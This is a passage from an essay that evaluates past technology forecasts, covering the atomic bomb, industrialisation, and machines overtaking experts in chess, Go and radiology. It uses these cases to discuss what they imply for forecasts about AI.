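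Yet they came close on the size of the explosion. They expected a 5 kg bomb to release about a tenth of its energy by splitting about half a kilogram of uranium. The Hiroshima bomb split a little under one kilogram. It contained far more uranium than they had planned for but split a far smaller share of it, so their two errors largely cancelled out.

Their forecast of the work involved was far too low, because here their errors did not cancel out. They estimated that 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 g of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, it would take six days to produce the critical mass they had calculated, but 500 days to produce the true critical mass. They thought a German plant might be too small to attract attention, but the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

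Franck and colleagues also got the physics right. Splitting a kilogram of uranium releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. They imagined a bomb with 20 kg of material, of which 6% (1.2 kg) would split, releasing as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT. They expected such a bomb to destroy about three square miles of a city. Hiroshima lost between four and five square miles to a somewhat smaller bomb, and Nagasaki, where hills blocked part of the blast, lost less than two.

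But the committee expected this bomb "ten years hence", although Groves had told Stimson in April that the first bombs might reach 20,000 tons. The committee probably knew too little about the design work other scientists were doing at Los Alamos. Others in the same project had much of the knowledge needed for a better forecast.

Groves's limit of 100,000 tons lasted six years. It was a guess about how far designers could improve a fission bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and can be made almost as large as its builders want. Bush and Conant had warned of this in 1944. According to *The Atomic Bomb*, the petition that Szilard circulated in July 1945 also forecast almost no limit to the destructive power of later bombs. Forecasters should trust a limit less if it comes from a particular design than if it comes from a law of nature.

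### How soon others would have it

Franck and colleagues expected the American monopoly to be short. Foreign scientists already knew the basic facts of nuclear power, and Russian physicists had understood them by 1940. Franck and colleagues also thought it very unlikely that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the Earth's land, had no large deposits of uranium. They estimated that other nations would need three or four years to catch up.

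Groves thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. He doubted that it had the ore or the industry. An official who asked well-informed people in 1945 would have heard estimates from three years to 20. Their reasons were a better guide than their rank, because anyone could ask how likely it was that such a huge country lacked uranium.

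The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies had helped the Soviet scientists, by most accounts saving them a year or two, so the short forecasts were right partly for a reason the forecasters hadn't given.

Secrecy also had an effect its supporters did not foresee. Frisch and Peierls had asked the British government to keep their memorandum secret because a rumour might "set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing about fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

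The Franck committee thought that if the United States postponed any demonstration of the bomb, rivals would have to work without knowing that it could be built. But Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so a delay would have gained less time than the committee hoped. The committee also expected other nations to catch up with the United States in eight or ten years. By 1955 the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, but the United States still had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one only in the late 1970s.

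### Dates for the bomb itself

Even people with full access to the secrets expected a bomb sooner than it came. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a British group that had followed up Frisch and Peierls's work, expected enough material for a bomb by the end of 1943. In June 1942 Bush and Conant expected a bomb in early 1944. By December Bush expected production to begin in late 1944 or early 1945 (Bush 1942, *Present Status and Future Program*). The first test took place on 16 July 1945.

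Forecasts of when the bomb would be ready became more accurate as less of the remaining work was new. The error shrank from about a year and a half to roughly six months once the scientists had a working chain reaction and knew which plants they had to build. In April 1945 Groves correctly predicted that the type of bomb later dropped on Hiroshima would be ready around 1 August.

They were much worse at judging a rival's progress. In December 1942 American officials feared that Germany might be as much as a year ahead, but German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

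### Defence, surprise attack and small groups

Frisch and Peierls had the central idea of nuclear deterrence in 1940. They saw that no shelter could protect large numbers of people, and wrote that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb."

Five years later Franck's committee knew much more about the bomb but had less confidence in deterrence. It argued that a country expecting to lose an arms race would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them all off at once. Retaliation would be difficult, because aircraft would have to carry the bombs to an enemy whose people and factories might be widely scattered.

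The committee therefore asked how the United States could scatter its people and industry. They calculated that ten tons of atomic explosives might destroy 500 square miles, so an attack would not be worthwhile if losing the people and industry in any area of that size would not cripple the country. They also gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, about twice the true figure. The United States never dispersed its cities, although China moved much of its heavy industry inland from 1964, partly because it feared attack. The committee's reasoning was sensible for the weapons it knew about, but it failed because hydrogen bombs made dispersal much less useful, while long-range missiles and submarines made retaliation far more certain.

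Stimson expected scientists to find cheaper methods and more common materials, which would bring the bomb within reach of "smaller nations or even groups". He warned that a small nation might then conquer a large, unsuspecting one within days. Cheaper methods did come. Pakistan, for example, enriched uranium with centrifuges, which use a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime plants needed. Israel, South Africa and North Korea also built bombs, but none of the four used one to conquer another country.

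Terrorists have also found the bomb harder to build than Stimson's warning suggests. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, looked for uranium in Australia in 1993 but attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas two years later. Stimson gave no date for his forecast about groups, so it could still come true and nobody can show that it was wrong.

### Control and conscience

Bohr hoped that the danger would bring nations together. In July 1944 he expected other countries to welcome an approach about common security and to cooperate loyally with the controls. Bush thought biological weapons might offer a way to start. Wellerstein's *Biological Warfare: Vannevar Bush's Entering Wedge* (2012) describes Bush's plan to seek scientific control of those weapons first, knowing that the bomb would soon follow.

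But Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected telling the world about the bomb as a step towards international control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Stimson doubted that any control system then under discussion would work, and thought inspectors would need rights that no country had ever granted. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority, building on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Bohr wrote in 1950 that the talks had so far failed.

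Governments eventually agreed on some controls. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their bombs, and nearly all the others promised not to build any and to let inspectors check their nuclear plants. Nobody had described such an arrangement before 1945. The forecasters had mostly considered either full international control or an unrestrained race.

The forecast that an arms race would follow without international control came true. Nobody tried such control, so we can never check the related forecast that it would have prevented the race.

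The forecasters were also poor judges of what people would find acceptable. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. Within a few years British and American aircraft were burning whole cities, and in 1945 Britain consented to the atomic attacks on Japan. Franck's committee noted that Americans opposed using poison gas, and thought they might well oppose the atomic bomb too. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% approved of its use.

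No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Many historians and political scientists think a taboo has developed against using them, like the one against poison gas. Franck's committee was right that such feelings could matter, but they developed only after the bombs had been dropped.

### Forecasts made after 1945

After Hiroshima, forecasters knew that the bomb worked, so their predictions need a separate table.

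| Forecast | Who and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The main purpose of armed forces will be to avert wars | Bernard Brodie, 1946 | Nuclear powers have fought each other only in limited clashes |
| The first Soviet bomb will most likely come in mid-1953 | CIA, 1948 and 1949 | August 1949 |
| The Castle Bravo test will yield about 6 million tons | American bomb designers, 1954 | 15 million tons |
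| Our children will have electricity "too cheap to meter" | Lewis Strauss, 1954 | Nuclear plants supply about 9% of the world's electricity, and people pay for it |
| Some nuclear weapons will go off within ten years | C. P. Snow, 1960 | None has in war |
| There may be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 | John F. Kennedy, 1963 | Six had tested a bomb, and Israel probably had one |
| Smoke from burning cities would darken and freeze the land | Richard Turco and colleagues, 1983 | Untested |

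Brodie, an American strategist, also expected other powers to be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years, which was about right. Others saw the importance of deterrence too. *International control of the atomic bomb*, a law journal article published soon after the war, argued that only fear of overwhelming retaliation would keep countries from using the bomb in a major war.

The CIA did worse than Bush and Conant, although it made its forecasts much closer to the event. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, it repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

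The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that predictions calculated from physics can also be wrong. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only one to add much to the explosion. The other did too, because very fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, was wrong about the economics. A nuclear plant needs very little fuel but is expensive to build, so even free fuel would not have made its electricity free. American military planners made a better forecast. In a paper the State Department later published, they warned that a country producing atomic energy for industry would be only a short step from a bomb. India took that step in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that it had promised to use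 peacefully. Japan and Germany ran many more reactors but did not build a bomb.

Kennedy's forecast was conditional. He feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers "unless we are successful" in stopping their spread. Fears like his helped bring about the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his warning may have helped prevent the outcome he forecast. Forecasts meant to change the outcome therefore can't be scored the same way as weather forecasts.

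Snow, a novelist and former government scientist, did claim certainty. The past 81 years without a nuclear war are evidence against his claim, but they are weaker evidence of a low risk than people often suppose. If the chance of nuclear war were 5% a year, the world would have had less than a 2% chance of avoiding one for that long. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 44%. So the record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5% or more, but it is hardly any help in distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. It is also biased, because after a large enough nuclear war there might be nobody left to study it.

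Nuclear winter is perhaps the most striking omission from the early forecasts. It was common knowledge that cities burn and that smoke blocks sunlight, but researchers combined these facts into a warning about the climate only in the early 1980s, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads. Later models have differed on how severe and how long the cooling would be, and nobody can test them fully without a war.

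### Why incentives predicted two countries better than twenty

Most of the successful forecasts needed few premises. Someone could predict a Soviet bomb knowing only that Soviet scientists understood the physics, that the country probably had uranium, and that Stalin would not leave his main rival with a monopoly. The prediction did not depend on who would be in office or what anyone would invent.

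But the same reasoning overestimated how many other countries would build bombs. By the 1960s several rich countries could have built one, and some had neighbours to fear. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave up. South Africa built six and later dismantled them. Some countries relied on an American promise to defend them, and others decided that a bomb would make them less safe or cost too much. Incentives were a good guide to how the two strongest rivals would act, since neither had a protector, but a much poorer guide to how other countries would act, since they had more ways to respond.

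Some writers base their forecasts about AI on competition. Genewein and colleagues, for example, argued that rivalry pushes states to adopt technologies that add to their power. The nuclear record supports this for leading states, but most states that could have acquired nuclear weapons did not.

### How many others saw it coming?

People remember the forecasters who were right and forget the rest. Suppose 50 writers each make five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. On average, one or two will get all five right, and later readers may credit them with insight.

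In July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos bet on the yield of the first atomic bomb test. Their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which he took because he arrived late and it was the only number left.

Wells gets more credit than he earned from readers who remember the name "atomic bombs" and the ruined cities but forget that his bombs went on exploding for weeks and his war led to a world state. He took much of his science from the chemist Frederick Soddy, to whose book on radium he dedicated the novel, so he was not the only person thinking about atomic weapons. He also influenced the outcome a little, since Szilard had read him.

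A fairer test is to look at people whose positions led them to write about the postwar bomb, whether or not they turned out to be right. Among American officials and advisers in 1944 and 1945, Bush, Conant and Stimson did not expect the monopoly to last, while Groves expected it to last for decades. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to use it to make the Soviet Union "more manageable", in the Department of Energy's words. Roosevelt and Churchill planned as if secrecy could continue after the war.

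The CERN Courier reports that many scientists in the Manhattan Project had begun to fear a postwar arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) had 68 signatures from the Chicago laboratory. Szilard also served on Franck's committee and wrote most of Einstein's letter, so the petition, the committee's report and the letter were not fully independent judgements. But Bohr, Bush and Stimson reached similar conclusions while working in quite different jobs.

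The forecast of an arms race can't be dismissed as hindsight, because many informed people made it and gave reasons that others could check at the time. The more detailed successes, such as Heinlein's plot, deserve much less weight.

Good forecasts also didn't help much. Bush and Conant's plan for international control never reached Roosevelt. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) calls the Franck Report prescient but notes that officials ignored it. Bush and Groves also disagreed, so a president who heard from both would still have had to decide which to believe.

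### What writers on AI take from the case

Some writers use Szilard to show that people can foresee a dangerous technology and act early. Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) examined his attempts at secrecy as an example. In 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard foresaw the danger correctly but couldn't get a handful of colleagues to agree on a response.

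In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the later attempts at control. They found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also expected governments to improvise more often than follow a grand strategy. That expectation is about how institutions behave, which the early nuclear forecasters were worst at predicting.

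Others use Szilard to show that people can't foresee when a technology will arrive. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that in 1939 Szilard could not have told Roosevelt that a bomb would be ready for testing in six years. It distinguishes easy predictions, such as whether a technology is coming, from hard ones, such as when.

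That is fair for 1939, but by the end of 1942 Bush could predict to within about six months when the bomb would be ready. If AI follows the same pattern, the timing of advances will become easier to predict once developers know which steps remain. But we may not be able to tell when that has happened, because AI developers have no equivalent of the critical mass from which to work out how much more they need.

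The supplement also treats it as known that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal. The nuclear record gives less support for that confidence. Forecasters were often right that a capability would exist and that it would be dangerous. Snow went further and said that disaster was certain within a decade, and he was wrong. An AI system with its own goals might leave people fewer chances to avoid disaster than bombs did, but the evidence for that has to come from what we know about AI.

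In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a strategy for AI on nuclear deterrence. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain a decisive lead in AI, and that fear of sabotage will restrain them all, as fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. The years of the American nuclear monopoly are a closer parallel than the later period of mutual deterrence, because only one side had the weapon. Some prominent people called for a preventive war on the Soviet Union in those years, but the American government decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The record suggests that states sometimes attack a weaker rival's programme, but gives little reason to expect them to attack a strong rival's.

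Critics think the comparison with bombs is misleading. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other leading figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects that comparing AI to nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. It suggests that AI is more like nuclear winter, a disruption that spreads through connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. It gives disinformation and political polarisation as early examples.

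The signatories could answer that they compared how much attention each risk deserves, not how the harm would come about. But if the critics are right, forecasting gets harder. Physicists worked out the power of a bomb five years before anyone built one, but they did not notice the risk of nuclear winter until nearly four decades after Hiroshima.

### Where the likeness breaks down

The early forecasters could calculate what a bomb would do to a city because they knew the energy in an atom of uranium and could compare the blast with ordinary explosives. Nobody has a similar formula for the effects of AI. Developers can often predict how well a larger model will score on a test, but not what millions of people and firms will do with it. The nuclear forecasters had no formula for how people would use their technology either, and Strauss was wrong when he predicted that it would make electricity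 cheap.

Countries can also keep a bomb for decades without using it, and ideally they never will. AI is useful every day, so its owners lose money whenever they hold it back. The long record of nuclear restraint is therefore weak evidence about whether states or companies would leave a powerful AI system unused.

A more serious difference is that people decide how a bomb is used. When Franck or Stimson asked what a country with the bomb would do, they were predicting human beings, about whom they already knew a great deal. Their success shows that a revolutionary weapon need not make the future unpredictable, but it does not test Vinge's claim, which is about a world where minds greater than ours make the decisions. The nuclear case is most relevant to the years around the arrival of human-level AI, while governments and companies still decide what AI is used for.

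Bombs also can't design their successors. People took only six years to raise the yield past Groves's 100,000 tons, even though they had to make every improvement themselves. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, forecasters who judge its limits from the designs they know could be proved wrong even sooner.

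## Other thresholds used as comparisons: industrialisation, chess, Go and radiology

People who expect AI to change the world mainly through the economy usually compare it to the Industrial Revolution rather than the atomic bomb. Britain's leading economists were well informed and lived through the early part of that revolution, and nearly all of them thought growth would have to stop.

### What the classical economists expected

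Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines were first used in industry. He thought a country could grow only as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed, and that Holland was getting close to this limit. He expected wages and profits to both be very low in a country that reached it.

According to Wrigley (2003), Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow geometrically when nothing checks it, while food supply can at best grow arithmetically. If both start at 1, and every 25 years population doubles while food rises by 1, then after 225 years population is 512 and food is 10. That much food could not support that many people, so hunger or restraint must hold the population down long before then.

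David Ricardo argued in 1817 that as a country grows, its farmers have to use worse land, so food costs more. Employers must then pay higher wages to keep workers fed, and profits fall until nobody has a reason to invest. Ricardo called this the stationary state. According to the HET Website, he and his followers thought it inevitable, though they accepted that trade and technical progress might postpone it. In 1848 John Stuart Mill still believed that the richest countries were on the verge of the stationary state. He differed mainly in welcoming it, because he hoped people would stop struggling to get ahead and learn to live better.

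The argument was a good one. In an article for VoxEU, the historian E. A. Wrigley points out that land then supplied wool, leather and timber as well as food, and also the charcoal that ironworkers needed to smelt ore. Making as much iron with charcoal as Britain was making by the mid-19th century would have required covering the whole country with trees.

The economists missed the importance of coal, which is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years. The table uses Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales.

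| Years | Energy used per year (thousand terajoules) | Share from coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 169 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 231 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 517 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835 | 92% |

Coal was therefore already supplying more than 60% of the country's energy when Smith wrote. He and his successors could see it burning in London grates, but until the 18th century it provided only heat. People and animals still did most of the work that needed movement, and they ate what the land produced. The steam engine removed the limit by turning heat into motion.

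The classical argument holds up well as a conditional forecast. An economy that depends on each year's plant growth stops growing, and Wrigley finds that no European country escaped this limit without fossil fuel. Italy in the 1860s still used energy much as Tudor England had. Ricardo was wrong to say that "the laws of nature" made the stationary state permanent, because the limit came from one source of energy. Groves's limit on the power of atomic bombs was wrong for a similar reason.

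Wrigley credits Karl Marx's generation with being the first to see clearly that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising. *The Communist Manifesto* came out in the same year as Mill's book. But people who expected growth to continue had very different views of what it would lead to. Marx expected workers to take power in the most industrial countries, but the communist revolutions that lasted happened mostly in farming countries such as Russia and China.

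### Why a slow threshold is hard to see across

Industrialisation was gradual, so no single test could show that it had happened, as an explosion could for the device the nuclear forecasters had in mind. Wrigley defines it by growth fast enough to double output every half-century or less, which means at least about 1.4% a year. A bad harvest could easily hide a year's growth at that rate, and nobody was publishing annual figures for national income. Even 20 years of such growth would raise output by only 32%, and much of the extra output went to feed a growing population.

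Even a slow change may not give forecasters enough evidence to correct themselves. Mill had 31 years more evidence than Ricardo, including 18 years of passenger railways, and still expected the stationary state. Wrigley, in a passage Macfarlane quotes, judges that people could reasonably fear until nearly the middle of the 19th century that England would stall as Holland had. The record was still too short for anyone to tell the start of lasting growth from another temporary boom.

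If AI reaches human level unevenly and spreads over decades, people living through the change could misread it in the same way. Early growth could also mislead them, because in the growth models, paths that later differ enormously can look almost identical for the first two doublings.

### Fields where machines caught up with experts

Some writers prefer comparisons with single fields in which machines overtook human experts or seemed about to. These cases have clearer dates, and several are now years old, so we can see what followed.

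| Field | Forecast | Who and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer will be world champion within ten years | Herbert Simon, 1957 | It took 40 years |
| Chess | Only a program with general intelligence will beat everyone | Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Deep Blue could only play chess |
| Chess | A person guiding a computer will be the strongest player | Garry Kasparov, 1998 | True for some years, but not now |
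| Go | A computer champion is about ten years away | Many experts before 2016 | AlphaGo won in 2016 |
| Go | The game is finished | Some commentators, 2016 | Millions still play |
| Radiology | AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | It does so on some narrow tasks |
| Radiology | Hospitals should stop training radiologists | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | There is a shortage of them |

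### Chess after 1997

Interest in chess did not collapse after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Wilkenfeld describes how the chess world watched Magnus Carlsen defend his title in London in November 2018 while much stronger programs played one another online. Chess.com, the largest website for playing the game, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, though many account holders rarely play.

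Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners. The Internet Chess Club (2025) recounts the first such match, which he played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Players later called these teams centaurs.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a 2013 program to judge the moves in eight centaur tournaments from 2005 to 2008 and in computer-only games from the same years. Centaurs produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the 2013 program's choices. But they did slightly worse than computers alone when Regan measured the size of the errors. The human partner's advantage in games lasting a few hours was therefore already doubtful ten years after León.

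It lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game that followed a line from a 2014 book. The book and the programs of the time recommended castling, which left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could then block the position and draw, and he found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to calculate. He won another game in 2017 with his own idea, which he then checked by computer.

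Soon afterwards such wins nearly disappeared. Edwards won the world correspondence title in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that one win followed an opponent's clerical error and the other came against someone who had apparently forfeited nearly all his games. The final's other 120 games included only one ordinary win. In some centaur teams, the human used to decide which program to trust when two disagreed, but Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice too.

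Kasparov's forecast was therefore right for between ten and twenty years, depending on how long the players had to think. Centaur chess in 2005 was not proof that people and machines would always do best together, because the period when they did was about to end.

### Go after 2016

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, recalls in *8 years later* that he expected to beat AlphaGo easily. He lost four games out of five. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's win came a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible.

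The number of South Koreans who can play Go fell by only 4% between 2015 and 2023, from about 9.2 million to 8.83 million, according to Dong-Ilbo's *‘알파고 쇼크 이후 10년’* (2026). Some people had predicted the end of the game after AlphaGo. The professional Kim Ji-seok told the newspaper that fans mainly want to watch two people do their utmost to win, rather than to see the correct move.

Go players also got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the best move KataGo could find. A smaller gap between the two estimates meant a better move. The quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

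They also looked at novel moves, meaning the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on their quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved by 0.60 points.

Memorising the program's choices does not seem to fully explain the improvement, because the moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total, also improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and by that stage almost every game has reached a position that neither player has seen before. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so something else could have contributed, but a sudden jump after 66 flat years is unlikely to be a coincidence.

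As Go players improved, their openings became less varied. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang et al., 2025) examined the standard patterns that players use to open the game in each corner of the board. For 15 years the four most popular patterns had made up 8–13% of those played, but their share rose to 37% after strong programs became public in 2017. The best professionals converged most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of those used by the top tenth of players, compared with 53% among the bottom tenth.

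Novelty can rise while variety falls, because professional players can all abandon traditional openings for the same few new ones. Shin and colleagues measured novelty by comparing each game with past games, while Choi and colleagues measured variety by comparing players with one another.

The programs aren't invincible either. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting a weakness another program had found. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two (Kwon, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*, 2026). But Segye Ilbo's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크* (2026) notes that he began the second game with two stones already on the board, a large advantage between professionals.

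### Radiology after 2016

At a Toronto conference in 2016, Hinton, whose research made today's neural networks possible, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. According to the New Republic, he added, "It might be 10 years." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling and remembers that none of the experts on stage objected.

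The ten years have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising nearly 7,500 posts in May 2026.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI could do from his advice about training radiologists, and the prediction did much better. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes a 2017 model, CheXNet, that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect a single condition in one kind of image. A Slashdot summary of Mousa's article adds that their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points in a new hospital, and that only 48% of radiologists use AI.

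Even an AI that read images perfectly would not have replaced all radiologists, because they spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to the same summary. If AI took over all of that work and the rest took as long as before, each radiologist could handle about 56% more cases (1/0.64 = 1.56). Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster. At that rate, they would grow by 56% in about 14 years, and hospitals would then need as many radiologists as before.

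Rules also affect whether AI can replace radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the big American public insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. In 2026 the head of New York City's public hospitals claimed that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. If the hospital head is right, part of Hinton's forecast could still come true once regulators allow the replacement.

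Hinton has since conceded that he thought too narrowly about image analysis and expected progress too soon, according to The Decoder. Gans and his co-authors made a better forecast in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) by looking at what radiologists do all day. They wrote that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging for the short and medium term, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. They didn't claim that radiologists would necessarily fill those roles.

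Forecasts like Hinton's also did harm. The young doctor who wrote the *New Republic* article knows people who chose other careers because of them.

### Programming, where the forecasts are still open

In 2025 machines reached the top level in programming contests. That September OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university competition, which no human team managed. Forecasts about the consequences are recent and harder to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later that was far from true across the industry, although Amodei said it was true at Anthropic.

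In May 2025 Amodei also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has since put more emphasis on AI changing and expanding some kinds of work. Companies such as Snap and Block have named AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, but a company may prefer that explanation to admitting that it hired too many people. The five years in Amodei's warning don't end until 2030.

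### Why consequences were harder to forecast

Forecasts of machine ability were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. Simon's date for a computer chess champion was 30 years too early, Go experts' date for a computer Go champion was about ten years too late, and Hinton was too optimistic about computers reading scans. But in each field, people were right to expect that machines would eventually do the task well.

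Forecasts of the consequences mostly erred by assuming that people would leave a field once machines could do its central task. People stayed in chess and Go because spectators care who is playing, and in radiology because the job includes other tasks and demand grew. Expertise in neural networks doesn't help much in predicting these factors, which may be why the economists' forecasts for radiology were better than Hinton's.

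In correspondence chess, by contrast, the human contribution almost vanished. It has few spectators, so the moves are nearly all that matters. Most paid work is closer to correspondence chess than to a world championship match. For example, patients may like a sympathetic doctor, but they mainly want the right diagnosis.

These famous cases may also be a biased sample. People retell the story of radiology because it's surprising. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, adds the example of accountants, who moved on to advisory work when spreadsheets took over their calculations. But before electronic computers, thousands of people worked as "computers", doing calculations by hand, and that occupation has gone. A fair count would have to start with every job whose central task a machine took over, not just a handful of well-known examples.

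### The rest of the world stayed human

In all these cases, one activity changed while people kept running everything around it. They organised tournaments, set insurance rules and decided how many scans to order. Deep Blue couldn't invent a better chess computer or persuade anyone to change the rules. When AI took over part of a job, people could move to the parts it couldn't do.

Human-level AI would remove much of that protection, because by definition it could do most of the other cognitive tasks too. Herpfer himself thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but only as long as AI doesn't reach general intelligence. Radiology is therefore useful evidence about the years before human-level AI, and about how long rules can delay a technology that already works. But we can learn little from it about the demand for human work once AI can also talk to the patient, advise the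 surgeon and teach the trainees.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Edwards and Gans both compare their examples to a canary in a coal mine. Edwards thinks chess shows that accountants, doctors and lawyers will be under pressure within a decade. Gans thinks the survival of radiologists' jobs, which seemed especially exposed, should make us more confident that AI won't displace people. Their conclusions differ because they chose different examples.

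Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed in the 19th century. To estimate how likely a man is to live another ten years, we can look at men of his age, at smokers, or at people with his illness, and we'll get a different answer each time. He belongs to all these groups, so we can't use the statistics to decide which one is right. Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest group for which we have reliable figures. That advice works for life insurance, but the narrowest group that includes human-level AI has no past members.

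In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a median estimate of ten years for AI that could do 90% of office-type jobs to actually do half of them. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, and shortens this because AI has spread faster so far. He uses chess and Go to estimate how long AI would take to pass the greatest human geniuses in most fields, and his median is four years. He therefore expects superhuman AI to exist before ordinary AI has finished spreading.

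Which of those two events comes first depends heavily on the comparison used. Chess programs took about nine years to go from first beating grandmasters to beating the world champion, while AlphaGo went from beating its first professional opponent to beating Lee Sedol in five months. The gap is longer in radiology, where most models in 2025, eight years after CheXNet, could still detect only one condition at a time. Games have clear rules and outcomes, so programs can practise against themselves millions of times, which isn't possible in medicine. Go may be a good guide for mathematics, where computers can check proofs, but radiology is probably a better one for running a hospital.

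How useful a comparison is depends on what caused the earlier result and whether that cause would still be present. It also helps to choose the group of past cases before looking at how they turned out, and to include cases that support the opposite conclusion. If several defensible groups give different answers, forecasting the full range reflects the uncertainty better than picking one answer.

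A large reference class with a perfect record isn't enough either. Ricardo could have pointed to every economy in history, since all of them had depended on the land and none had grown rapidly for long. But the dependence on land that had limited their growth was already disappearing in Britain, where he lived.

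## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Several researchers have scored large sets of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead. They report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how they judged success.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019) searched for evidence on its behalf in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises.

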